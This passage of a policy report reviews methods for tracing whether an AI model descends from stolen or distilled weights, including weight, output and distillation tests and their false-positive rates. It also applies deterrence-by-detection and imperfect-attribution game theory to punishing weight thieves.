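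A formula then turns the four results into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above, and suggestive but inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90. If it cannot make one of the comparisons, it substitutes the average score of unrelated pairs so that missing evidence does not look like a resemblance. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant.

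They tested the tool on 15 public models whose makers had documented the parents, comparing each with eight candidates. Thirteen of the models counted towards the score, and the tool picked the true parent for all 13, each with a probability of at least 0.94. It produced no false positives among 107 hard negatives (pairs from different model families), the highest of which scored 0.66. The other two models had a structure or file format that the tool could not fully handle. It found no match for one and abstained on the other, as its designers had expected.

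These results are excellent, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-positive rate were 2.8 per cent, 107 independent comparisons would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no error, so the experiment cannot rule out a rate of 1 or 2 per cent. The pairs also reuse the same models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret their perfect score as "no errors at this scale", and they describe every match as statistically consistent with descent, not as proof of it.

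The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Merging usually averages the parents' weights, so the sampled weights of the merged model are roughly the same average of the parents' samples. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, the tool estimated 37, 35 and 29. This could help if a thief merged stolen weights with public ones, but the tester has to guess the parent models first. If the list of candidates is wrong, the estimated proportions mean something else or nothing.

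Other white-box tests compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text, but unrelated models can look surprisingly alike on these tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven public models with no common descent, using 200 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pair had an internal similarity between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier test called REEF treated scores below 0.5 as the sign of unrelated models, so it would not have classified any of these pairs as unrelated. One small Qwen model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

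Part of the problem was a flaw in the usual similarity formula, which gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. Correcting the formula solved the problem for random numbers but not for the real models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the seven models' weights with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training on similar text makes models internally similar. Their own test tracks how the internal numbers change from layer to layer, and they report that it separates related from unrelated models much better.

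A well-chosen signal avoids much of this overlap. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, measured how a model's internal numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, a difference that comes largely from safety training. They matched all 76 descendants they tested to the correct family out of six. Independently trained models had similarity scores close to zero. Two heavily altered descendants of Llama 3.1-8B scored roughly 0.3 to 0.6 against their relatives, a weaker match but still well above the scores for independently trained models.

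### Comparing the answers

If the suspect is available only as a paid service, the tester has to work from its answers. The tester can give both models the same prompts and count how often they respond alike, but good models give the same answers to many questions, such as what the capital of France is, even when they are unrelated.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how much agreement to expect between models' predictions. They gave 250 unfinished sentences to 32 public models from nine developer families and recorded the 20 likeliest next words or word fragments for each sentence. The score for two models is the number of entries their lists share divided by the number of different entries across both lists. The main version reads these lists from just before the model's final layer, so it requires the weights file. A version that uses only the final output separated related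 groups from unrelated ones slightly better and still worked with only the top five entries.

Pairs of models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, and three models averaged 0.39 when compared with the public models they came from. But models that had trained on identical data, without sharing any weights, scored 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, they still scored slightly higher than the three derived models, 0.35 against 0.33. A high score may therefore mean only that two companies trained on the same text, which is common and often legal. Wu and colleagues recommend using the method to narrow a list of candidates, not as proof on its own.

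The signal survives ordinary compression fairly well, but at four bits per weight the method can barely distinguish a compressed copy from a closely related model. A model compressed to eight bits per weight scored 0.92 against the original. At four bits, two models scored 0.85 and 0.82 against their originals. The most similar pair of different models in the study, a Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, scored 0.81.

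Five of the 32 models are distillations that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models (the bases) on the output of its R1 model (the teacher). TokenPrint ranked the true base first among 33 candidates in one case and second in the other four. It did much worse at detecting the teacher's influence. In a separate comparison of 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for the teacher, the distilled models did not stand out as a group.

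Another approach is to search for prompts on which the parent behaves peculiarly. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LLMPrint that does this. The owner picks two words and uses a computer to find a string of text that makes the parent slightly more likely to begin its answer with one than with the other. The preference has to be slight so that an unrelated model has no particular reason to share it. All other words have to be much less likely, so that fine-tuning doesn't easily disturb the result.

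The owner repeats this for about 300 pairs of words and records the parent's preferences as a string of ones and zeros. The tester then gives the suspect the same prompts and counts the matches. To decide how many matches are enough, Hu and colleagues first measure how often models known to be unrelated match by chance. Constructing the prompts requires full access to the parent and takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor. With black-box access to the suspect, the tester repeats each prompt 100 times to estimate the preference, or 30,000 queries in all. A company could make this difficult by limiting queries.

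The researchers tested LLMPrint on five base models, using 463 variants that had been fine-tuned or otherwise further trained and 230 that had been compressed. With grey-box access, it detected 90 to 97 per cent of the further-trained variants, depending on the base model, and 88 to 96 per cent of the compressed ones. With black-box access, it detected 87 to 96 per cent and 81 to 98 per cent respectively. The false-positive rate was zero in most settings and 1.5 per cent in the worst. The variants it missed had mostly deteriorated, some by about 20 per cent on standard benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring because a thief wants a model that still works.

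*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model repeats its supposed parent's unusual mistakes, much as a teacher suspects copying when two exam papers contain the same odd errors. The test uses 40 questions, selected from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, that the parent answers wrongly. On each one, the parent must firmly choose the same wrong option whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The tester then asks the suspect each question four times, with the four options in a different order each time, which takes only 160 queries.

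On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. LLMPrint detected 7.1 per cent on the same benchmark and ranked the pairs close to chance. This is much worse than its original results, and the prompt format probably explains much of the difference. Many of the fingerprints came from models that continue raw text, while the suspects received the questions through a chat format. When Zhang and colleagues used raw text throughout, an older test ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma did, although Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

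The researchers built this benchmark alongside their own test, so another team might find a smaller gap. Still, an error rate measured in one setting can be badly wrong in another. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports an extreme case from a different problem, detecting whether a service that resells access to a model secretly substitutes a cheaper one. Some tests calibrated on fresh conversations flagged genuine models in long conversations at rates of up to 100 per cent. Someone who intends to accuse a company needs error rates for the way that company deploys its model.

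### Distillation leaves weaker evidence

White-box comparison with the teacher cannot detect pure distillation, because the student's weights do not come from the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to every test of this type, and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent by definition. Any evidence from the student itself has to come from how it writes, which also depends on all the other text it learned from. Developers' usage logs are a separate source of evidence.

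Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that looking at the student alone was unreliable, because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. They therefore compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For a piece of text from a candidate teacher, let ℓ be the average prediction error per token. The score is

*score* = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

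A high score means that the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's text since the earlier version. The tester averages the scores for each candidate teacher and looks for an average clearly higher than the rest. This requires the probabilities that both versions assign to the text, which a closed service may not reveal. The earlier version must also be one that the same distillation has not already affected.

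The researchers distilled 24 student models themselves and kept the 19 that improved. When one of four candidates was known to be the teacher, the method identified it correctly for all 19. When the method also had to determine whether any candidate was the teacher, it detected distillation in only 13. It detected all 12 students of two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not.

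The method is also less accurate when it has not been calibrated on the teacher in question. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent when the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, and 60.5 per cent when they left a teacher out. With a teacher left out and also missing from the list of candidates, the method named the wrong teacher in five of 19 cases. It did better on seven public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, detecting six of them and making no false identifications when the researchers removed R1 from the list.

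But when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. This matters because many closed models show customers only their answers or a summary of the reasoning. Although the developer could run the test with the full reasoning, a distiller who never saw that reasoning could not have learned to imitate it directly. The study covers one teacher and one final stage of training, but a commercial model may have learned from several teachers at different stages.

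Lineage tests can work better with more preparation. *Poster* (2026) describes training practice models, some with distillation and some without, and then checking which group the suspect resembles. In a small controlled experiment, the two groups separated completely. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) addresses a thief who steals weights and then distils them into a new "student" model. For its test to work, the developer must have watermarked the original model before the theft, giving it a faint statistical preference for certain words that students can inherit. The test flagged 79 and 81 per cent of the texts from two such students, against 1.4 and 1.3 per cent from students of unmarked models.

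### What a false-positive rate means for 10,000 models

A test that is right about a single suspect 99 times in 100 may still be useless for searching a large collection. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 public models, of which five really descend from its stolen weights. The test has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it detects 95 per cent of true descendants, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It will find 4.75 of the five on average. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 9,995, or about 100 innocent models. The share of flagged models that are true descendants is

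4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 4.5%

Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because even a test that found all five would still raise the 100 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct improves much only when the false-positive rate falls.

| False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged | True descendants found | Share of flagged models that are true descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
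| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 4.75 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1 | 4.75 | 98% |

None of the black-box experiments above comes close to demonstrating the rate in the last row. Stemma's benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is about seven errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models without a single false alarm. The exact test from Zhu and colleagues avoids the need for so many comparisons by calculating the probability instead of counting errors, as long as its assumptions hold. It needs both models' weights, so for now searching public downloads is much more practical than searching commercial services.

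A positive result is stronger evidence when there is already a reason to suspect a particular model. Suppose other evidence, such as an employee who left for the suspect's maker or a record of unusual data transfers, puts the probability of descent at 50 per cent. A positive result from the same test, with its 1 per cent error rate, then raises that probability to about 99 per cent. An investigator could also run a cheap test on all 10,000 models and a more accurate one on the hundred or so it flags. But two tests that each have a 1 per cent error rate do not necessarily have a combined error rate of one in 10,000, because the same shared training data might cause both to err.

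False alarms also accumulate when one suspect is tested against many possible parents. With 50 candidates and a 1 per cent error rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 40 per cent if the errors are independent. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that rival tests wrongly linked more unrelated models to a parent as the pool of candidates grew.

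Their alternative tests all the candidates together. The software measures how far the suspect's responses are from those of each candidate on up to 100,000 prompts. It then checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates and counting how often an equally extreme result appears. If the candidate stands out, the software adds it to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out.

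The mathematical guarantee is that, given enough prompts, the list will contain every true ancestor with a probability that the tester chooses, such as 95 per cent. The guarantee limits only omissions. A list that named every candidate would satisfy it, so some models on the list may not be ancestors.

In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 entries. The full benchmark covered 455 models, none with more than three billion weights.

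False accusations are harder to rule out. The calculation of chance assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally close to the suspect, but the TokenPrint results give a reason to doubt this, because shared training data makes some unrelated models more similar. Qiu and colleagues also found that models from the same family could look like a true parent in larger pools. They present the list as a preliminary screen to be followed by more expensive checks, such as expert review, and that seems the right use for it.

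### From public models to stolen ones

Nearly all of these figures come from open models with documented parents. Hu and colleagues chose variants by download count, and Xu and Sheng chose theirs by number of likes. The makers of such models usually have no reason to hide where the weights came from. Some researchers simulated an uncooperative owner, but none tested stolen weights that an actual thief was trying to disguise. A determined thief can weaken some of the signals, so detection rates for disguised weights are probably lower than those above. Zhang and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their claims and say that a Stemma score should not be the sole basis for enforcement.

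The experiments also mainly used models with between 100 million and 70 billion weights, and frontier models can be far larger. The reason descendants keep traces should apply at any size, but the error rates might differ for larger models.

Outsiders can't test a stolen model that the thief keeps private. Even if a company released software written by the stolen model, the code might not be enough for a black-box test, which depends on the tester choosing the questions. A watermark might help, but only if the developer had planted it in advance and enough marked text became public.

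The developer must also provide something to compare the suspect with. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that fingerprints and watermarks both require the owner to compute or embed them. modelDNA's reference database covers 37 base models with downloadable weights, so it can't recognise a descendant of a frontier model whose weights are secret.

A developer can run the comparison itself, but then others have only its word for the result. Publishing the weights would settle the matter, but it would also give away what the developer was trying to protect. The developer could instead place the weights, or a fingerprint of them, in escrow with an independent laboratory. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, but it contains statistics from the secret weights, so a developer might reasonably want to limit who sees it. The laboratory should record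 the deposit before any dispute starts, so that the accused can't object that the developer chose its questions after seeing which answers would match.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. Xu and Sheng propose that a developer publish a short code derived from its model's fingerprint, along with a zero-knowledge proof, so that others can check that the developer calculated the code correctly from the weights without seeing the weights themselves. The design is still theoretical. Until something like it works for frontier models, a developer that wants outsiders to believe a match will need an examiner both sides accept, which the dispute over Pangu lacked.

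## Deterrence by detection: from a matching model to a punished thief

An examiner whom both sides accept could establish that a suspect model descends from a developer's secret weights, but the thief would still have the weights and would not yet have faced any penalty. Whether such a finding deters the next thief depends on what usually follows it. The phrase "deterrence by detection" makes this easy to overlook because it comes from a military proposal in which detection happens before the damage.

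### Surveillance aircraft as a deterrent

*Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) proposes using continuous surveillance to deter China or Russia from seizing an American ally's territory before anyone can respond. Such an attack is easier if the attacker can hide what it is doing, as Russia did when it initially denied fighting in Ukraine. The three analysts, who worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence research institute, recommended watching the places where such an attack is most likely with 92 unmanned aircraft, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe. The aircraft would come from existing fleets and cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate.

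They wrote that the reasoning would be familiar to police officers and parents: people are less likely to misbehave when they know someone is watching. The proposal was aimed at opportunistic governments, which act if they see an easy gain and otherwise hold back. The aircraft were not stealthy, which helped because a government that could see them would know it was being watched.

Surveillance was supposed to deter attacks in several ways. Early warning would give the allies time to move forces into place, making an attack less likely to succeed. Recordings would show who was responsible and justify a response, and exposure would damage the attacker's reputation. The aircraft only had to catch enough to make an attacker doubt it would succeed. *Deterrence by detection* (Mahnken and Kim, 2021) presented the same idea to NATO as a way for members to watch the alliance's eastern flank without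 buying more expensive satellites and crewed aircraft.

In *Bad Idea* (2021), an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Emily Harding argued against deterrence by detection because the sensors were inadequate. Even 46 aircraft would revisit parts of the western Pacific only periodically, and analysts would still have to recognise what the cameras had recorded. An aggressor that went undetected would learn that it could continue.

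Harding's larger objection was that the United States had not shown a credible will to respond. Russia had suffered limited consequences for taking Crimea and interfering in elections, despite plenty of public evidence. Governments that are caught deny what they did or make accusations of their own, and a government that publishes secret intelligence can lose its source.

Sharp, Mahnken and Sadov (2023), in *Extending Deterrence by Detection*, replied that nobody had proposed detection without retaliation. The original study had called its idea "far from a panacea" and had discussed assembling forces to defeat an attack. In early 2022 Western governments detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and published what they knew, but Russia still invaded. Sharp and colleagues think the surveillance was excellent but the threat behind it was too weak. Their reply is fair, but they concede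 much of Harding's second point. Both sides agree that detection deters a determined attacker only if a credible response is likely to follow.

### Before the act and after it

Early warning was the strongest part of the military proposal. Lineage tests can't provide it, because they require a model that someone has already stolen, but they can supply evidence to justify a penalty. The closest equivalent to the aircraft is an intrusion alarm on the servers that hold the weights.

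The aircraft's operators also know where to look, because an army invading Taiwan has to cross the Taiwan Strait. A developer has no equivalent place to watch, since a thief can keep using stolen weights on a private computer indefinitely. The developer can make its forensic work visible, for example by announcing that it tests every major new model, but this will worry only thieves who intend to release the stolen model or sell access to it.

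Harding's concern about losing sources also applies to weights. If a developer publishes the exact questions it uses to recognise its model, it helps a thief train the stolen copy to answer them differently. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then the developer needs an independent examiner to vouch for the result, and a foreign government may still call the examiner biased.

Some potential weight thieves resemble the opportunists in the original theory. An employee with access might copy the weights if nobody seemed to be paying attention, and a company might buy a cheap copy if it expected nobody to ask where it came from. But the possibility of exposure alone will probably not stop a determined attacker, such as an intelligence service that has spent a year preparing an operation.

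### Four steps from theft to penalty

Each step between a theft and a penalty can fail. Suppose the stolen model has a 0.5 chance of surfacing somewhere that allows testing. If it does, the lineage test has a 0.9 chance of giving a conclusive match, investigators then have a 0.6 chance of naming the right thief, and a government or court then has a 0.3 chance of imposing a penalty. The chance that all four steps succeed is

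0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08

This is *a* in the inequality from the first section. If attempting the theft costs almost nothing, the penalty *F* has to exceed *B* ÷ *a* to deter it, where *B* is the weights' value to the thief. The table shows how much each improvement would help.

| Change | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the weights' value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.3 |
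| The test always gives a conclusive match | 9% | 11.1 |
| Investigators always name the right thief | 14% | 7.4 |
| The stolen model always surfaces | 16% | 6.2 |
| A penalty is twice as likely (0.6) | 16% | 6.2 |
| The first three steps always succeed | 30% | 3.3 |

To deter the theft of weights worth $1 billion to the thief, the penalty would have to cost the thief more than $12 billion. A perfect lineage test would reduce that figure by only about $1.2 billion, because the test was already the most reliable step. Doubling the odds of a penalty would halve the penalty required. Even if technology made the first three steps certain, seven in ten thieves would still escape punishment.

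These odds are invented, and the results depend on them. A test might give a conclusive match only 40 per cent of the time if the thief had disguised the model or allowed only limited queries. The overall chance of a penalty would then be 3.6 per cent, and a perfect test would multiply it by two and a half, to 9 per cent. The steps can also affect one another. A government might be more willing to act on a match that no expert disputes. If a perfect test also raised the odds at the penalty step from 0.3 to 0.4, the overall chance would be 12 per cent.

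The chance of a penalty also depends on the thief. If an intelligence service runs the model only on its own computers, the chance that the model surfaces might be 0.05, which cuts the overall chance of a penalty to 0.8 per cent. An employee who sells a copy is easier to identify and lives within reach of the police. If the chance of naming the right person is 0.8 and the chance of a penalty after that is 0.9, the employee's overall chance of punishment is 32 per cent.

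Nobody can yet replace these figures with measured ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That count evidently leaves out the leaks that RAND listed. Without a set of known thefts, researchers can't calculate how many led to a penalty.

### Stolen hacking tools and their buyers

The theft of some American hacking tools partly shows how the later steps work. Like weights, these tools are files that a thief can copy and pass on. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits from an American defence contractor between 2022 and 2025. The Record reports that Williams sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency and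 received a seven-year prison sentence in February 2026.

On the day of the sentence, the American government imposed sanctions on the broker, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker had already resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The penalties therefore punished the insider fully and the foreign broker partly, but could not recover the tools from whoever had bought them.

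The sanctions also suggest that American officials have rarely used some of the available penalties. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes them as the first enforcement action under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act allows sanctions on people who benefit from stolen trade secrets as well as on the thieves. One use in three years is low, but officials may have considered other cases or handled them under other laws. Just Security lists other options against distillers, including the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. The government has the legal means to punish a company that uses stolen weights, but it is unclear when it would do so.

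### A game with several suspects

The chance of naming the right thief depends on how many others might have committed the theft and how often they steal, but the four-step calculation treats it as a fixed number. Thieves also adjust to the victim's habits. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem mathematically for cyberattacks in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*.

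The model is a game between one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and it either attacks or holds back. The defender may then see evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of the malicious code, but this evidence can be misleading. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains by punishing the guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one.

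Let *x* be the attacker's gain divided by the harm that punishment would cause it, which corresponds to *B* ÷ *F* for stolen weights. The attacker attacks if

*x* > (chance of punishment if it attacks) − (chance of punishment if it holds back)

The four-step calculation left out the chance that an innocent company is punished by mistake, which must be subtracted from the thief's chance of punishment. If the thief's chance is 8 per cent and the innocent company's is 3 per cent, stealing adds only 5 percentage points to the risk. Wrongful penalties are therefore not only unjust but also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to be blamed either way has less reason not to steal.

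The defender punishes a suspect if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*, where *y* is the benefit of punishing someone divided by the extra loss from punishing the wrong party. A defender with a *y* of 0.25 has to be more than 75 per cent sure. The defender calculates the probability of guilt by combining the evidence with its beliefs about how often each suspect attacks.

The defender can make three sorts of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each:

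- **Detection failure** means missing an attack that happened. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetence. With weights, the stolen model may never surface, or the lineage test may miss it.
- **A false alarm** means seeing an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the Democratic Party in Michigan had hired the hackers as a test. A lineage test raises a false alarm when it flags an independently trained model.
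- **Misidentification** means blaming the wrong party for a real attack. In 1998 American investigators traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and suspected Iraq. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. With weights, the match may be correct while the accusation of theft falls on the wrong company.

### How one thief gives others cover

Suppose two governments, A and B, each take 20 per cent of their opportunities to steal, and a theft by either is equally likely to leave a particular piece of evidence. Ignoring false alarms, if that evidence appears, there is a 50 per cent probability that each government is guilty. If A starts taking 60 per cent of its opportunities, the same evidence means a 75 per cent probability that A is guilty and a 25 per cent probability that B is.

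B is now less likely to face punishment for a theft, so it steals more often too. Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. These increases don't continue without limit, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would look at least as guilty as before and face at least as much punishment.

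By the same logic, a defender can't safely ignore the less aggressive suspects. If American officials assumed China was behind every theft of weights, any other government or company could steal them with little risk. More of the thefts that looked Chinese would then be someone else's work, which would make it harder to punish China for those it did commit. Baliga and colleagues make this argument against the 2018 American cyber strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia.

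Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes a theft for which the United States did not retaliate because it was unsure who was responsible. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been rogue Chinese civilians or from another country.

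### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

In this model, more accurate evidence can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which mistakes become rarer. In the table, "helps" includes cases where nothing changes.

| Change in attribution | Effect on deterrence | Example with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Catching more attacks whose perpetrators are always clear | Helps | Finding more stolen models together with access logs that identify the thief |
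| Missing an attack that the defender would have failed to pin on the attacker anyway | Helps | Overlooking a stolen model whose trail would cast doubt on other cases |
| Fewer false alarms | Helps | A lower false-positive rate in lineage tests |
| Catching more attacks while identifying perpetrators equally well | Helps | Testing more models, if the new cases are as easy to trace as the old |
| Catching more attacks whose perpetrators are especially hard to identify | Can backfire | Finding more stolen models that have passed through several owners |
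| Refining evidence that is already strong enough to lead to punishment | Can backfire | Adding a watermark that survives in only some stolen copies |

The strangest result is in the second row, where the defender detects an attack but can't attribute it to anyone. That attack resembles attacks by someone else and weakens the evidence against them, so the defender would deter more attackers if it had never noticed it. This isn't a reason for a developer to avoid looking for stolen models, since it can't know in advance which cases will be confusing and may need to know about a theft for other reasons.

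False alarms matter for the same reason as in the previous section's screening example. When detection and identification are independent, the defender's confidence in its evidence depends on the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A lineage test that finds 95 per cent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models has a ratio of 95. Finding every descendant would raise the ratio to 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 950.

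Baliga and colleagues show how extra detection can backfire, using an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are its possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all the Israeli ones look Israeli, while half the Saudi ones look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli is then Israeli 76 per cent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

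Now Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Only 38 per cent of the attacks that look Saudi really are, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the share of Israeli-looking attacks that really come from Israel falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating for those too, and both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

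Something similar could happen with weights if governments treated possession of a stolen model as evidence of theft. Suppose companies in a country stole nearly all the stolen models that investigators find there. Investigators then use better tests and find many more, most of them supplied by foreign thieves. Possession is now weaker evidence of who stole the weights, and officials may become reluctant to punish anyone for possession. Investigators can avoid this by recording the new cases as "stolen, thief unknown" and keeping them separate from cases with evidence of who broke in.

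### Why a conclusive test can weaken other evidence

Better evidence can also backfire with only one suspect. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, suspicious traces appear 75 per cent of the time when there is an attack and 25 per cent of the time when there is not. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from being punished. The defender is willing to punish if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely.

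The equilibrium attack rate is 25 per cent. At that rate, suspicious traces are equally likely to come from an attack (0.25 × 0.75) or an accident (0.75 × 0.25). If attacks were rarer, the defender would stop punishing on those traces, and the attacker would attack more. If attacks were more common, the defender would always punish, and the attacker would stop.

The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. These attacks previously left only suspicious traces, so suspicious traces without the code now follow just half of all attacks. At the old attack rate, the attacker would be guilty in only 40 per cent of the cases where such traces appeared, and the defender would no longer punish for them. The defender would always punish when it found the code, but a 25 per cent risk of punishment isn't enough to deter an attacker whose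 gain is worth a 33 per cent risk.

Attacks therefore increase from a rate of 25 per cent to 33 per cent, at which point suspicious traces without the code again mean a 50 per cent chance of guilt. The discovery has given the attacker a new defence, because when the code is missing, the defender has more reason to think that nothing happened.

A highly reliable watermark could give weight thieves the same defence. If everyone knew that a developer's weights carried one, a suspect model without it would seem less likely to have been stolen, even if a thief had removed the watermark and other evidence pointed to theft.

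For now, this is probably a minor concern. The loss in the example comes entirely from the defender giving up punishments it used to impose on weaker evidence. There is no public record of anyone punishing the theft of frontier weights on weak evidence, so a defender with a conclusive test would have few such punishments to give up. In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence never weakens when new evidence leads the defender to correctly punish an attack that would otherwise have gone unpunished. The danger would grow if governments began to penalize companies on circumstantial evidence and then came to expect a perfect match every time.

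The model also leaves out Harding's main objection. The model assumes that a defender who is sure who attacked will want to punish them. If officials would still hesitate because they feared retaliation or wanted a trade agreement, better evidence of any sort would achieve less than the model predicts.

### The holder of the model may not be the thief

A lineage match identifies the parent model, but not how the suspect model's maker obtained the weights. The maker may have stolen them, bought them from a broker, or downloaded them from someone who had posted them under a false name. If a thief posted stolen weights online under a new name and 1,000 other people made their own versions, a perfect lineage test would identify all 1,000 versions as descendants, even though the thief made none of them.

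Investigators of stolen hacking tools already face this problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Coruna, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones, had passed from one group to another, and nobody knew how. The security company iVerify said such capabilities were moving from commercial surveillance companies to states and then to criminals. Copying model weights takes more storage and bandwidth, but each new holder can pass them on in the same way.

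To trace the thief, investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, payments, messages or testimony. A developer can help by giving each data centre a slightly different marked copy, so that investigators can tell which data centre a stolen copy came from. They would still have to work out who took it.

Punishing buyers can still deter some thefts. If companies refuse stolen weights because they fear sanctions, a thief who planned to sell them has fewer customers, so *B* falls. This is the logic behind penalizing people who benefit from stolen trade secrets. Punishing buyers doesn't deter a government that steals weights for its own use, and it is fair only if officials can distinguish buyers who knew the weights were stolen from those who were deceived.

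A thief may also try to frame someone else. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues' model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate a party that is already aggressive, because the defender will readily believe it is guilty. They will also prefer a party whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify, because planted evidence seems especially convincing when that party's real attacks nearly always leave clear evidence.

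A thief who steals weights could frame another country by breaking in with tools associated with it or releasing the model through a company there. The lineage test would correctly show a match but would not reveal the deception. A government with a reputation for stealing technology would be the obvious one to frame, and it could also say it might have been framed when it was guilty.

The accuser may be dishonest too. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) and *FIT-Print* (2025) examine how a developer could rig a fingerprint to match a rival's independent model. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a test based on models' answers, recommends backing up a match with documents or a comparison of the weights, and giving the accused a way to contest the result.

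### Which penalties to threaten, and against whom

In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a harsher penalty to the defender's options always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. The defender may choose the milder penalty in uncertain cases where it would otherwise have used the harsh one, and attackers expect this.

Publicly naming a company is one such mild penalty. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 American agencies named six Chinese companies over distillation. Naming thieves strengthens deterrence if it leads to sanctions, but it may weaken deterrence if officials do it to avoid the harder decision about sanctions. Even a mild penalty adds some deterrence when the alternative was to do nothing.

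The defender does better if it can commit itself in advance, for instance through a published policy that officials would find hard to ignore. Each attacker then attacks less often, or at most as often as before. The best policy can involve punishing more often after strong evidence but less often after weaker evidence. As Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off". In one example, a defender without a commitment punishes half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. With a commitment, it should punish 75 per cent of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, because the firmer threat deters so many attacks that moderate evidence is more likely than before to be a false alarm.

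For weights, such a policy might promise sanctions when an independent examiner finds a match and investigators can also show how the company obtained the file. A match alone would lead only to an investigation. Companies would know what to expect, and a rival could not trigger sanctions against a company just by planting a stolen model on its servers.

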